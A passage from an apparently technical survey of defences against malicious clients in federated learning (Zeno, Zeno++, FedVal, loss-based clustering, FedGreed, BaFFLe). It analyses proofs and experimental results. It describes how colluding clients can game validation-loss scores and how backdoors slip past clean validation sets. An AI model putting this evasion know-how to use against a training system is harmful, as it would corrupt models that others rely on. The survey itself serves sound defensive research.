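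Xie and colleagues describe this as converging as fast as training without faults. That description fits the part that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but the other part stays the same however long training lasts. Clients can reduce it by using larger batches, which lower $V$.

### Why the surviving faulty updates do limited harm

The proof compares the updates that the server admits with honest ones:

1. Rank all the updates by score, and rank the honest ones separately. The $i$-th best update overall scores at least as high as the $i$-th best honest one, because the honest updates are all in the larger ranking. Since $b \ge q$, there are enough honest updates to match every admitted update in this way.
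2. The server takes the average of the admitted updates, which it has not tested. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the loss after the average step is no higher than the average of the losses after the separate steps. If it is not, two good steps may lead into different valleys with a hill between them. The penalty covers this case if $\rho$ is large enough for the curvature.
3. The admitted updates therefore do about as well on the test examples as the matching honest ones, and ordinary theory describes the progress of an average of honest gradients.
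4. Averaging over possible test samples turns this statement about $f_r$ into one about $F$.

The earlier example illustrates the first two steps. Three of the ten clients are colluders who send 2, and the loss at $w$ is $(w-6)^2$. The honest values have losses of 0, 4, 4, 9, 9, 25 and 25, and each 2 has a loss of 16. With $b=3$ and no penalty, the server drops the three values with the highest losses, which are the honest 1 and 11 and one of the 2s. It admits two colluders, but each has a lower loss than the honest clients it drops. The average of the admitted values is about 4.86, with a loss of 1.3, whereas Krum chose 2, with a loss of 16.

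In practice the penalty is smaller than the second step requires. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the experimental setting $\rho = 0.0005$ corresponds to $\beta = 0.1$, which is large enough only for slight downward curvature. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that non-convex problems need a larger $\rho$, but a large penalty would make the score less sensitive to the loss, so they keep the penalty small and assume the loss is locally convex.

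### The cost of guessing the number of attackers

The server has to choose $b$ without knowing $q$. Suppose 12 of 20 clients are faulty. If $b=12$, the factor $R$ is

$$\frac{(12-12+1)(20-12)}{(20-12)^2} = \frac{8}{64} = 0.125.$$

At $b=12$ the factor is $1/8$, the variance of an average of eight honest gradients when each has a variance of 1. The factor rises to 0.67 at $b=14$ and to $5 \times 8/16 = 2.5$ at $b=16$. At $b=16$ the server averages only four updates, and the bound on the noise exceeds the variance of a single honest gradient.

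Part of this increase comes from the proof technique. The average of four honest gradients picked at random would have variance $V/4$. The bound is ten times larger because it has to hold even if the ranking selects the four least favourable ones. Overestimating the number of attackers adds noise, but the noise in practice is probably well below the bound of $2.5V$.

If $b$ is below $q$, the theorem gives no guarantee. Molodtsov and colleagues tried three values of $b$ on electrocardiograms from five hospitals, with each hospital as one client. The task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The table gives the geometric mean of the model's sensitivity and specificity, where 1 is perfect.

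| Clients dropped by Zeno | No attack | Flipped labels, 3 of 5 | Random gradients, 3 of 5 | IPM, 4 of 5 | ALIE, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=2$ | 0.921 | 0.014 | 0.163 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| $b=3$ | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| $b=4$ | 0.860 | 0.735 | 0.824 | 0.930 | 0.930 |

Dropping one client too many did far less harm than dropping one too few. Under label flipping, the score was 0.735 with $b=4$ and 0.014 with $b=2$.

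Two results don't follow the theorem. ALIE, which keeps malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones, defeated Zeno at $b=2$ although only two clients were malicious. Several of the theorem's other conditions were doubtful, because the hospitals' data differed, each client trained for a full pass over its data, and the server's 100 test recordings came from an outside dataset. Under IPM, an attack from *Fall of Empires*, Zeno succeeded at $b=3$ against four attackers. This is probably because the attackers sent the honest average multiplied by $-0.5$, so averaging one such update with an honest one would still give an update in the right direction, at a quarter of the length.

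### Drawing the test examples after the updates arrive

In Zeno, the server draws the test examples only after it has received all the gradients. Xie and colleagues assume that attackers may know the distribution of the test data but not the particular examples. An attacker that knew the examples could fit its update to them.

Suppose the examples are the numbers $-1$ and $+1$, equally common, and the loss of a model $x$ on an example $z$ is $(x-z)^2/2$. The current model is $x=0$, which has the lowest possible average loss, 0.5. An honest client with a large batch therefore proposes almost no change. An attacker who knows that the server will test on $+1$ proposes a move to $x=1$. This update ranks first because it lowers the loss on that example from 0.5 to 0, but it raises the average loss to 1.

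If the server draws the example later, a single attacker can't be sure of success. Two colluders can get around this by proposing $x=1$ and $x=-1$. One of their updates will rank above the honest client's whichever example the server draws, so a server that drops two of the three updates always adopts a faulty one. The loss then doubles, even though all four conditions of the theorem hold and, under the theorem, it should barely increase when steps are small and honest batches are large.

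Molodtsov and colleagues point out that the fault is in the last step of the proof. When Xie and colleagues average over test samples, they treat the new model as independent of the sample. But the server has just used that sample to choose the updates, so the new model will tend to look better on those examples than it really is.

In the example above, a single test example is not enough, although Xie and colleagues conclude that it is enough in theory because the variance of $f_r$ does not appear in the theorem. With 100 test examples, the move to $x=1$ would win only if their mean exceeded 0.5, which is five standard deviations from zero. Colluders could still get smaller moves accepted, but these would do less damage.

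Molodtsov and colleagues prove a bound that includes the missing dependence for their own rule, BANT. BANT weights each update by how much it lowers the loss on $N$ trial examples and ignores any update that raises it, so the server does not have to guess the number of attackers. Part of each weight carries over from earlier rounds. For convex losses, the bound contains an error $\zeta(N)$ that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, and another term for differences between honest clients. In their tests on CIFAR-10, BANT trained stably with trial sets of 100 to 1,000 images. *ByGARS* (2020) also replaces the fixed number of rejections with weights, which are reputation scores that the server computes from a small auxiliary dataset.

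A server with little clean data soon runs out of new test examples. If it keeps reusing the same set, clients can learn something each round from the new global model about which updates passed. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) examines the same problem in statistics, where an analyst who chooses each hypothesis after seeing earlier test results can overfit the test set. It proposes letting the analyst query the set only through an algorithm that limits what the answers reveal. Zeno has no such protection, so it needs a large enough supply of test examples to keep them secret.

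### Clients with different data, and backdoors

The main theorem assumes that honest clients draw their data from one distribution. Xie and colleagues add a version for clients with different data, in which $F$ is the average loss over all clients and the test loss must still match $F$. They assume the server can see the entire dataset. This suits volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out parts of a dataset it owns, but in federated learning the server cannot see the clients' data.

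The bound is also very loose. If $s=b/m$ is the share of clients that the server drops, the part that does not shrink with more rounds is

$$\frac{4}{m}V + \left(4s + 2s^2\,\frac{m-q}{m-b}\right)G.$$

With $m=20$ and $b=q=12$, this comes to $0.2V + 3.12G$. But the squared gradient of $F$ cannot exceed $G$ under the same assumptions, so the bound gives no information. The term $4sG$ alone reaches $G$ once the server drops a quarter of the clients.

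Neither version covers backdoors. A small gradient means that small changes to the model would hardly reduce its average loss, which can be true of a model with a backdoor. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a non-convex loss can be flat at a poor model.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which either 8 or 12 were faulty. Honest clients used batches of 100 images, and the server tested on four images per round. They ran each experiment ten times.

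In one test, faulty clients trained on false labels, with class 0 swapped for class 9, 1 for 8 and so on. With 8 faulty clients, Zeno did about as well as Krum, and with 12 it did much better than Krum, the median or the mean. In a harsher test, modelled on a hardware fault that flips the sign of numbers, all faulty clients sent the same reversed gradient. With 12 faulty clients, training failed catastrophically with every method except Zeno.

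The plain mean did surprisingly well in the second test when 8 of the 20 clients were faulty. If honest gradients are close to $g$ and the faulty ones are $-g$, the mean is about $(12-8)g/20 = 0.2g$, which has the same direction as $g$. With 12 faulty clients, the mean is about $-0.2g$, so every step increases the loss.

When clients held different parts of the data and some trained on false labels, Zeno still made reasonable progress, while Krum did much worse. The server drew its test images from the whole dataset, as the theory requires. Zeno also worked with a single test image per round. This last result does not support the theoretical claim, because none of the faulty clients tried to exploit the score.

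Molodtsov and colleagues later ran Zeno on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, dropping three per round ($b = 3$). Accuracy was 91.0% without an attack, 83.8% when four clients sent reversed gradients, and 10.0%, the level of random guessing, when four used ALIE. All their attacks involved at least four malicious clients, so the results show what happens when $b$ is too small and do not test the theorem.

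### Zeno++: testing updates one at a time

Zeno needs updates from every client before it can rank them. In asynchronous training, the server changes the model as soon as any client responds. This avoids delays from slow devices, but the server has no other updates to rank the new one against. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold.

The server computes a gradient $v$ on its own validation data and refreshes it from time to time in the background. When a client's gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of $v$, calls the result $g$, and accepts it if

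$$\gamma\langle v,g\rangle - \rho\|g\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon.$$

The inner product $\langle v,g\rangle$ is large when the two gradients point the same way. Multiplied by $\gamma$, it approximates how far a small step would lower the validation loss, so the server does not have to run the model again for every update. The constant $\epsilon$ makes the test more lenient.

Because $g$ and $v$ have the same length, the test depends on the angle $\theta$ between them. An update passes if $\cos\theta \ge \rho/\gamma - \epsilon/\|v\|^2$. In the experiments, $\rho=0.002$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, so the threshold is $-0.08$ when $v$ has length 1. When $v$ is shorter than about 0.31, every update passes, even one that points in the opposite direction. But the server is then shrinking every update to the length of $v$, which limits the harm each can do.

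On CIFAR-10, the server kept 2,500 of the 50,000 training images for validation and divided the rest among ten clients. Attackers sent the true gradient multiplied by $-10$. With four attackers, Zeno++ trained slightly more slowly than undefended training without an attack, and with eight it still made progress. It also did much better than training on the server's 2,500 images alone, so the clients' data were contributing. However, Zeno++ wrongly rejected about half of all honest updates. Kardam, an earlier defence that checks how abruptly a client's gradients change, rejected nearly 99% of honest updates.

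The convergence theorem for Zeno++ sets no limit on the number of attackers. It includes a term for the gap between the validation gradient and the true one, so the guarantee itself depends on the quality of the server's data. It measures time in accepted updates and does not bound how long the server may wait for one. Xie and colleagues also derive an error that vanishes as training gets longer and steps get smaller. This requires the penalty $\rho$ to shrink more slowly than $\gamma$, so eventually even a gradient identical to $v$ would fail the test. For updates to keep passing, part of the error has to remain.

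In *SecureAFL*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Zeno++ with their own defence. The server had 100 clean examples drawn from all the clients' data. The attackers made up 20% of clients and knew every client's updates and the defence in use. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with 100 classes.

| Test error rate, Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, Zeno++ | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, Zeno++ |
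|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Random noise | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| MinMax | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

On CIFAR-10, Zeno++ prevented most of the damage and did slightly better against the adaptive attack than SecureAFL, which had an error rate of 0.35. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive attack largely succeeded. Zeno++ did worst on a driving dataset where the model predicts a number. Three of the four attacks made training with Zeno++ diverge, while the same attacks only made the undefended model less accurate.

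Under Zeno++, five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded on 37% to 54% of the targeted images, compared with 88% to 100% without a defence. The error rate on ordinary images also rose to between 43% and 63%.

Zeno++ became much less accurate when Gao and colleagues gave each client a more uneven mix of classes, even under simple attacks. They attribute this to a growing mismatch between the server's data and the clients'. But the server's examples came from all the clients together, so the sample was not skewed towards any of them. A more likely cause is that an honest client with unusual data looks harmful when the server tests its gradient alone.

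## Choosing or weighting clients by validation loss: FedVal, loss-based clustering and FedGreed

LFR and Zeno rank clients by loss and drop a preset number of them. In FedVal, loss-based clustering and FedGreed, the server instead uses the losses to decide how many clients to admit or how much weight to give each one.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed how a wrong estimate of the number of attackers affects a server that can only compare clients with one another. If the server assumes too few attackers, the error can be arbitrarily large. If it assumes $\hat f$ attackers among $n$ clients and there are only $f$, the best possible guarantee on the squared error, relative to the spread of the honest updates, is proportional to $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$. For 100 clients and 10 attackers, this ratio is 0.125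 when the server assumes 10 attackers and 0.8 when it assumes 40.

Random client selection still gives a server reason to prepare for many. *FedVal* considers a federation where 10% of clients are malicious and the server draws 30 per round. The average round contains three attackers, but about one round in 500 contains nine or more. (The paper equates nine out of 30 with a 40% limit, but it is 30%.)

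### FedVal: weights from the loss on each class

FedVal, which its developers presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, gives every client a score and uses the scores as weights. The validation set is balanced, with equally many examples of each class, and ten per class were enough in the tests. Each round has six steps:

1. The server runs each client's model on the validation set and records its loss on every class, $L_{k,d}$ for class $k$ and client $d$.
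2. For each class, it computes the clients' mean loss $\bar L_k$ and their mean absolute deviation $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the average distance of a client's loss from that mean.
3. It expresses each client's result in these units, $z_{k,d} = (\bar L_k - L_{k,d})/\mathrm{MAD}_k$. A positive value means that the client predicts the class better than average. The server does the same for the loss on the whole set, which gives $z_{\text{all},d}$.
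4. It adds up the results. With the settings from the experiments, the score for $K$ classes is

$$S_d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} 3\,(b_k z_{k,d} + 3) + 5\,(z_{\text{all},d} + 3), \qquad b_k = \max\!\left(1, \left(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L_{\text{all}}}\right)^{s}\right).$$

5. It sets negative scores to zero and averages the updates in proportion to the scores.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 for five values of the exponent $s$ (the current one, and that value plus or minus 0.5 and 5) and keeps the global model with the lowest validation loss. The exponent starts at 3.

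The factor $b_k$ gives a class more weight when the clients as a group predict it badly. A client that predicts such a class well can therefore get a high score even if it predicts other classes poorly.

The paper introduces this factor to make the model fairer across classes, but the formula suggests that it also helps exclude attackers. Suppose a share $p$ of the round's clients is malicious, all with the same high loss on every class, while the honest clients share a lower one. Each attacker then lies $1/(2p)$ deviations below the mean, however high its loss. If every $b_k$ is 1, a client's score reaches zero at three deviations below the mean, so the server excludes the attackers only if they are at most a sixth of the round's clients. If 80% of the clients were malicious, they would hold 63% of the total weight.

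A larger exponent $s$, however, can reduce the attackers' scores to zero. If one of ten classes has a mean loss 50% above the overall mean and the others do not exceed it, the formula gives the attackers a score of zero once $s$ reaches about 9.4. The server can raise $s$ by 5 in each round, so it could reach that value in two rounds. The paper does not report this calculation.

### Loss-based clustering and its bound

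*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (August 2025) replaces the fixed number of rejections with a split into two groups:

1. The server computes the loss of each client's model on its trusted dataset.
2. It places one centre at the lowest loss and another at the highest, and assigns every client to the nearer centre. It then moves each centre to the mean of its group, assigns the clients again, and stops when the groups no longer change.
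3. It averages the models in the low-loss group and discards the rest.

The paper's argument that one honest client per round is enough covers the simplest case, where the server adopts only the model with the lowest loss. Let $f$ be the true loss, $f^*$ its lowest possible value, and $\delta$ the largest gap between the true loss and the loss on the server's data, for any model. If $\mathcal{N}_t$ is the set of $N_t$ honest clients in a round and $x_i$ is client $i$'s model, the new global model $x_{t+1}$ satisfies

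$$f(x_{t+1}) - f^* \le \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}_t}\bigl(f(x_i)-f^*\bigr) + 2\delta.$$

The new model's optimality gap is at most the average gap of the honest models plus $2\delta$. The adopted model has the lowest loss on the server's data, so its loss there is no higher than the honest models' average. Converting the true loss to the server's loss and back adds $\delta$ to the bound each way. The attackers' models do not appear in the bound.

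The paper states that, under suitable assumptions, $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/M$ for $M$ trusted examples. That is optimistic, because the average of $M$ random losses normally differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$. Four times as much data would then only halve $\delta$.

The restriction to a single adopted model matters more. Suppose one honest client has a loss of 1 and three attackers have losses of 2, 2 and 10. The low-loss group contains the honest client and two of the attackers, and the inequality above doesn't cover the average of their models. The algorithm may therefore need more than one honest client, even though the argument needs only one. The paper also mentions convergence bounds over many rounds, for convex and non-convex losses, but omits the theorems and proofs.

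### FedGreed: testing the average before adopting it

The same four researchers proposed another rule in the same month. Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, let the server test combinations of models as well as single ones:

1. The server computes each model's loss on its trusted data and sorts the models from best to worst.
2. It takes the best model as its candidate.
3. It adds the next model in the order and tests the equal-weight average of all the models so far. For the $j$-th model $x_{(j)}$, the new average is $\frac{j-1}{j}x_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{j}x_{(j)}$.
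4. If the loss falls, the average becomes the new candidate and the server returns to step 3. If not, it stops and adopts the candidate it already has.

The final model never has a higher loss on the trusted data than the best single model. The bound above therefore holds for FedGreed however many clients it admits, even if the loss is not convex. Zeno's theorem needs an extra condition on curvature because its server never tests the average it adopts. Kritharakis and colleagues note that the guarantee for their clustering rule requires a known lower bound on the number of honest clients. They also report a convergence result for FedGreed, again without the proof.

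The additional tests take little compute. With ten clients, loss-based clustering evaluates ten models per round, FedVal evaluates 15 (the ten clients' models and five candidates for the global model), and FedGreed evaluates at most 19.

### Five clients under the three rules

The rules can treat the same clients differently, as an invented example shows. A model consists of two numbers, one for a common class and one for a rare class, and its loss on each class is the squared error of the corresponding number. The validation set gives both classes equal weight. Clients A, B and C are honest and hold data from only the common class. D is honest but holds data from only the rare class, and E is malicious.

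| Client | Errors (common, rare) | Loss, common | Loss, rare | Overall loss | Clustering | FedGreed | FedVal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 1.5 | 0.04 | 2.25 | 1.145 | admitted | admitted | 18.8% |
| B | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.250 | admitted | admitted | 17.3% |
| C | 0.6, 1.5 | 0.36 | 2.25 | 1.305 | admitted | admitted | 16.5% |
| D | 1.8, 0 | 3.24 | 0 | 1.620 | rejected | admitted | 45.5% |
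| E | 1.2, 1.6 | 1.44 | 2.56 | 2.000 | rejected | rejected | 1.8% |

Clustering starts with centres at 1.145 and 2.000. D's loss of 1.620 is closer to the upper centre, so the server rejects D along with the attacker. Averaging A, B and C gives a loss of 1.13, which is worse than the 0.96 from averaging all five clients.

FedGreed starts with client A, which has a validation loss of 1.145. Adding B lowers the loss to 1.136, adding C lowers it to 1.130, and adding D lowers it to 0.77 because D supplies what the other three lack. Adding E would raise the loss to 0.96, so the server stops at four clients.

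With $s=3$, FedVal already gives D the largest weight, 23.8%, although D has the second-highest overall loss. E still gets 10%. The server also tries $s=8$, which reduces the validation loss from 0.85 to 0.73. The table shows the resulting weights.

Whether clustering admits D depends on how harmful the attacker, E, is. If E had a loss of 3, the server would put D in the low-loss group and admit it. If E were absent, D would have the highest loss and the server would reject only D. The algorithm forms two groups whenever the losses differ, so it rejects at least one client even in a round without attackers.

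FedGreed can also leave out D, because it stops at the first model that doesn't lower the loss. If C's error on the common class were 0.9 instead of 0.6, adding C would raise the loss from 1.136 to 1.145, and the server would never test D, even though the average of A, B, C and D would have a loss of 0.81. Kritharakis and colleagues describe their rule as choosing the best of all the successive averages, which would find this combination, but their printed algorithm stops before reaching it.

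Weighting makes it easier to keep unusual clients, but it can also give attackers a small influence. This happened with AutoBANT, a variant of BANT in which the server searches for the weights that give the combined update the lowest loss on its trial data. On the hospitals' heart recordings, with two of the five hospitals using the ALIE attack, AutoBANT scored 0.892 and BANT 0.947, where 1 is perfect. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute AutoBANT's weaker results under this attack to its search method, which leaves malicious clients with small but non-zero weights.

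### Tests with half or more of the clients malicious

*FedVal* reports that training still converged when 80% of clients were malicious and attacked the model directly. LFR and Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, failed when 40% were malicious. LFR dropped 40% of the clients in each round. When 40% of all clients are malicious, random selection produces rounds with a higher share than that over a third of the time, so LFR must sometimes have kept malicious clients.

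The advantage was smaller with 10% malicious clients. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits from 3,597 writers, each writer was one client and the server sampled 30 clients per round. FedVal and LFR both excluded every malicious update that would have had a noticeable effect, but LFR also discarded many honest ones and ended with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 40 clients and ten sampled per round, the two methods did about equally well when clients had uneven mixes of classes and the server clipped the updates and added noise for privacy. Without those privacy measures, FedVal was slightly better.

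Both also gave almost complete protection when 10% or 20% of clients labelled horses as deer. A balanced validation set contains horses, so a model that learns to classify them as deer has a higher validation loss.

The test of loss-based clustering had a larger share of malicious clients, five of ten, but was easier in other respects because all clients took part in every round and the data were IID. The attackers flipped labels, reversed their updates or added random noise, starting in round 15 of 50. Fashion-MNIST, in the table below, consists of small images of clothing.

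| Accuracy (%), five of ten clients malicious | MNIST, clustering | MNIST, Multi-Krum | Fashion-MNIST, clustering | Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.53 | 98.48 | 88.90 | 89.14 | 67.03 | 66.64 |
| Flipped labels | 98.41 | 49.82 | 88.67 | 43.11 | 64.90 | 65.06 |
| Reversed updates | 98.41 | 98.26 | 88.90 | 88.75 | 65.48 | 65.46 |
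| Random noise | 98.34 | 98.31 | 88.86 | 88.66 | 64.89 | 65.37 |

No attack lowered the accuracy of clustering by more than about two percentage points. Accuracy with the plain mean dropped below 40% in every attacked case, and to 1.94% on CIFAR-10 with reversed updates. Multi-Krum came closest to clustering. It did slightly better in two cases on CIFAR-10, and collapsed only when attackers flipped labels on the two easier datasets. However, Multi-Krum was given the exact number of attackers, which clustering did not have.

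FedGreed's tests included up to eight malicious clients out of ten. With moderately uneven data, it reached 82.7% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under label flipping and 83.7% under random noise, while Multi-Krum reached 1.0% and 10.0%. FedGreed's accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, at 52.5% under label flipping and 32.8% under random noise, compared with about 64% without an attack.

The three papers assume very different amounts of clean data. On CIFAR-10, one validation image per class was enough for FedVal to withstand direct attacks on the model, but it needed 75 images in total against the horse-to-deer attack. The servers in the other two papers scored models on part of the standard test set, which for CIFAR-10 meant 5,000 images, as many as the average client had for training. Neither paper compares its rule with a model trained on those images alone, a comparison Xie and colleagues made for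 Zeno++, so it is unclear how much the server gained from the clients when most of them were malicious.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A server can mistake an honest client for an attacker if the validation examples don't resemble that client's data. *Advances and Open Challenges in Federated Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of federated training for large general-purpose models, warns that honest updates may score poorly when clients work on different tasks. It adds that what a validation set should measure is often unclear for these models. *FedGuard* states that defences based on trusted data become much less effective when the clients' data differ strongly.

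FedVal addresses this problem by testing each class separately. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. Under most rules, the global model's accuracy on those two classes stayed close to zero. FedVal learned them by giving more weight to the clients that had them. LFR partly learned them, because the clients with incomplete data had higher losses and the server dropped a few of them each round. A balanced validation set can therefore favour unusual clients if they are unusual in having more classes than the rest.

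A client that can predict only one class is a harder case. Suppose nine clients predict nine classes equally well, and a tenth predicts only the remaining class. The tenth lies five deviations below the mean on each common class and on the whole set, and five above it on its own class. FedVal gives it a score of zero unless $b_k$ for that class exceeds about 3.7. With $s=3$, the clients' mean loss on that class must be at least 1.54 times the overall mean. That is likely for a class missing from nine of the ten clients' training data, but less likely for one they predict only slightly worse than the others. FedVal still rejects clients outright, even though the paper claims that score-based methods never discard good parameters.

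FedVal's largest reported gains are on classes and groups with few examples. FEMNIST has about four times as many examples of each digit as of each letter, and lowercase letters are the rarest. The model trained with FedVal recognised 53% of lowercase letters, compared with 32% for plain averaging, and accuracy on the common classes was similar.

For ACSIncome, a dataset of incomes from a US census survey, the score also included recall for each demographic group. Recall is the share of actual positive cases that a model finds. For under-represented groups, it rose from 19% with plain averaging to 50% with FedVal. Indigenous peoples of North America and the category "Other" benefited most. This use of FedVal requires the server to know which group each validation example belongs to.

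These figures measure fairness, and the paper mentions no attack in either test. The comparison with LFR on FEMNIST is also uneven, because FedVal's validation set was balanced across classes, like the test set, while LFR's had the same mix of classes as the training data. Part of FedVal's lead over LFR may therefore come from the choice of validation examples.

Loss-based clustering makes no allowance for unusual clients. Its developers justify the rule by arguing that honest clients with similar data should have low losses, and they leave non-IID data to future work. FedGreed does more for unusual clients, because it can include a model with a high loss if that model improves the average. Kritharakis and colleagues tested it on clients with different mixes of classes, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter $a$ controls how uneven the mixes are. The table uses $a=1$ for moderate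 differences and $a=0.1$ for strong ones, with five of ten clients malicious.

| Accuracy (%), Kritharakis and colleagues | No attack, FedGreed | Flipped labels, FedGreed | Flipped labels, Multi-Krum | Noise, FedGreed | Noise, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, moderate | 98.22 | 97.91 | 38.98 | 97.93 | 97.88 |
| MNIST, strong | 97.81 | 94.19 | 40.51 | 93.59 | 83.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST, moderate | 88.82 | 86.60 | 54.04 | 87.17 | 86.61 |
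| Fashion-MNIST, strong | 82.39 | 72.35 | 43.76 | 11.68 | 71.89 |
| CIFAR-10, moderate | 65.25 | 61.56 | 22.65 | 61.62 | 10.96 |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 49.93 | 37.55 | 20.69 | 10.07 | 16.16 |

Without an attack, FedGreed lost little accuracy by rejecting honest clients. On CIFAR-10 with strong differences between clients' data, it reached 49.9% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the plain mean. Krum, which adopts a single client's model, reached only 19.7%.

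FedGreed, however, ended below 20% accuracy in seven of the nine tests that combined random noise with strong differences between clients' data. Three attackers among ten clients were enough to reduce it to 19.4% on Fashion-MNIST, where Multi-Krum scored 79.8%. Kritharakis and colleagues call this vulnerability rare, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. An attacker can send random noise without knowing anything about the defence or the other clients.

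They attribute the failure to the weakness of the best single model. When each client has seen only a few classes, even the best client's model does little to reduce the loss on the whole validation set, and a malicious model may have a similar loss. FedGreed's guarantee still holds, but it only ensures a result no worse than a poor model.

Cross-entropy's heavy penalty for confident mistakes may add to the problem. A model that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. An honest client's model trained on two classes may be nearly perfect on those but give the right answer a probability of only 0.01 on the other eight, for an average loss of about 3.7. Ranking by loss would then favour the uniform model, even though its predictions carry no information. It is unknown whether the noisy models in these tests produced such uniform predictions.

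All these experiments took the validation examples from the same dataset as the clients' data, so the two differed only in class proportions. *VARS-FL* (2026), which selects clients by validation loss in networks of connected devices, suggests that proportions alone may matter little. Its results for 100 clients hardly changed when a balanced validation set replaced one of 110,407 examples in their natural proportions. The paper adds that the set must be large enough for changes in the loss to stand out from sampling noise.

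*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tested a server dataset with no examples of three classes. Its method, BR-DRAG, compares the direction of each update with one computed from the server's data. It keeps the part of the update that agrees with the server's direction, whereas a trust score would scale down the whole update. BR-DRAG with the incomplete dataset still did better than FLTrust with a complete one.

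Tests are more realistic when the server's data come from a different source than the clients' data, but few experiments do this. One is the hospital experiment of Molodtsov and colleagues, in which the server's 100 heart recordings came from a public collection and not from the five hospitals. BANT scored 0.953 without an attack, close to the 0.956 of undefended training, and between 0.946 and 0.956 under four attacks. The 100 outside recordings therefore represented the hospitals well enough for this task. Molodtsov and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a server sample that represents every client, because collecting one would undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

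Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, use the server's data for training as well. They combine this with a filter and the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. They build on an earlier method for clients with non-IID data, designed to work with a small server dataset that may not resemble the clients' data.

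### Attackers who coordinate

None of the three designs was tested against an adaptive attacker in its own paper. The direct attack on the model in FedVal's tests is a version of one that Shejwalkar and colleagues used against Multi-Krum, but its strength is fixed rather than tuned to the defence. In the tests of clustering and FedGreed, each malicious client acted alone. BANT was tested against ALIE and IPM, in which attackers coordinate their updates, but neither attack targets the loss on the trial data.

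Malicious clients could benefit from coordinating because FedVal and clustering both judge each client relative to the others. *FedVal* acknowledges that one malicious client could shift the mean so that others can get smaller attacks through. With ten clients, a single enormous loss puts its sender five deviations below the mean and everyone else about 0.56 above it, so a moderately harmful update gets nearly the same weight as an honest one. In clustering, the same enormous loss pulls the centre of the high-loss group away from the other clients, so the moderately harmful update ends up in the low-loss group.

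The paper considers this mostly irrelevant for classification, on the grounds that the loss there has an inherent limit. However, cross-entropy has no such limit unless the software caps it. The paper suggests restricting the loss to a reasonable range for regression, and doing the same for classification would help but only partly solve the problem.

FedGreed is less exposed, because an enormous loss only puts a client's model last in the ranking. But the server uses the same trusted examples to rank the models and to test their averages, so a malicious model that predicts those examples well can enter the average early and stay in it, whatever it does on other inputs.

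## Testing for backdoors with held-out predictions: BaFFLe and TAG

The rules described so far score updates by their error or loss on clean examples, so they do not detect a backdoor unless the validation set contains the attacker's chosen inputs, which is unlikely when those inputs are rare.

Suppose a model is wrong only about cars photographed against a striped background, which it labels as birds, and such cars make up 0.1% of all inputs. A random validation set of 100 examples has a 90% chance of containing none of them ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$). In that case, the model makes no mistakes on the set, and the server has no reason to reject it. A set of 3,000 examples has a 95% chance of containing at least one such car, but one mistake in 3,000 raises the measured error by only 0.03 percentage points, which could easily pass for noise. If the attacker's trigger is a small pattern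 added to the image, no clean example contains it, however many the server collects.

BaFFLe and TAG look for side effects of a backdoor, since learning one may also change some predictions on ordinary inputs. Breaking down errors by class can show changes that don't appear in the overall error. For example, with 1,000 validation images split equally among ten classes, a new model might mislabel five more cars and five fewer ships than the old one. The overall error would be the same, but the error on cars would be five percentage points higher.

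### BaFFLe: comparing a new model with earlier ones

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, proposed that clients test the new global model after every round. The server may also run the test on data of its own. A round works as follows:

1. The server combines the clients' updates into a new global model in the usual way.
2. It picks $n$ clients at random as validators and sends them the new model together with the last $\ell+1$ models it accepted.
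3. Each validator runs all these models on its own labelled data. For every class, it measures two errors, the share of its examples that belong to the class and get a wrong label, and the share that wrongly get this class as their label. It then computes how much each error changed from one model to the next. With ten classes, every step from one model to the next gives 20 numbers, which the validator treats as one point.
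4. The validator checks whether the newest point is an outlier among the earlier ones and votes to accept or reject the new model.
5. If at least $q$ validators vote to reject, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one.

The outlier test in step 4 uses the local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own nearest neighbours. A factor near 1 means the point is about as closely surrounded as its neighbours. If earlier points lie about 0.5 apart and the new one lies 4 away from the nearest of them, its factor is roughly 8.

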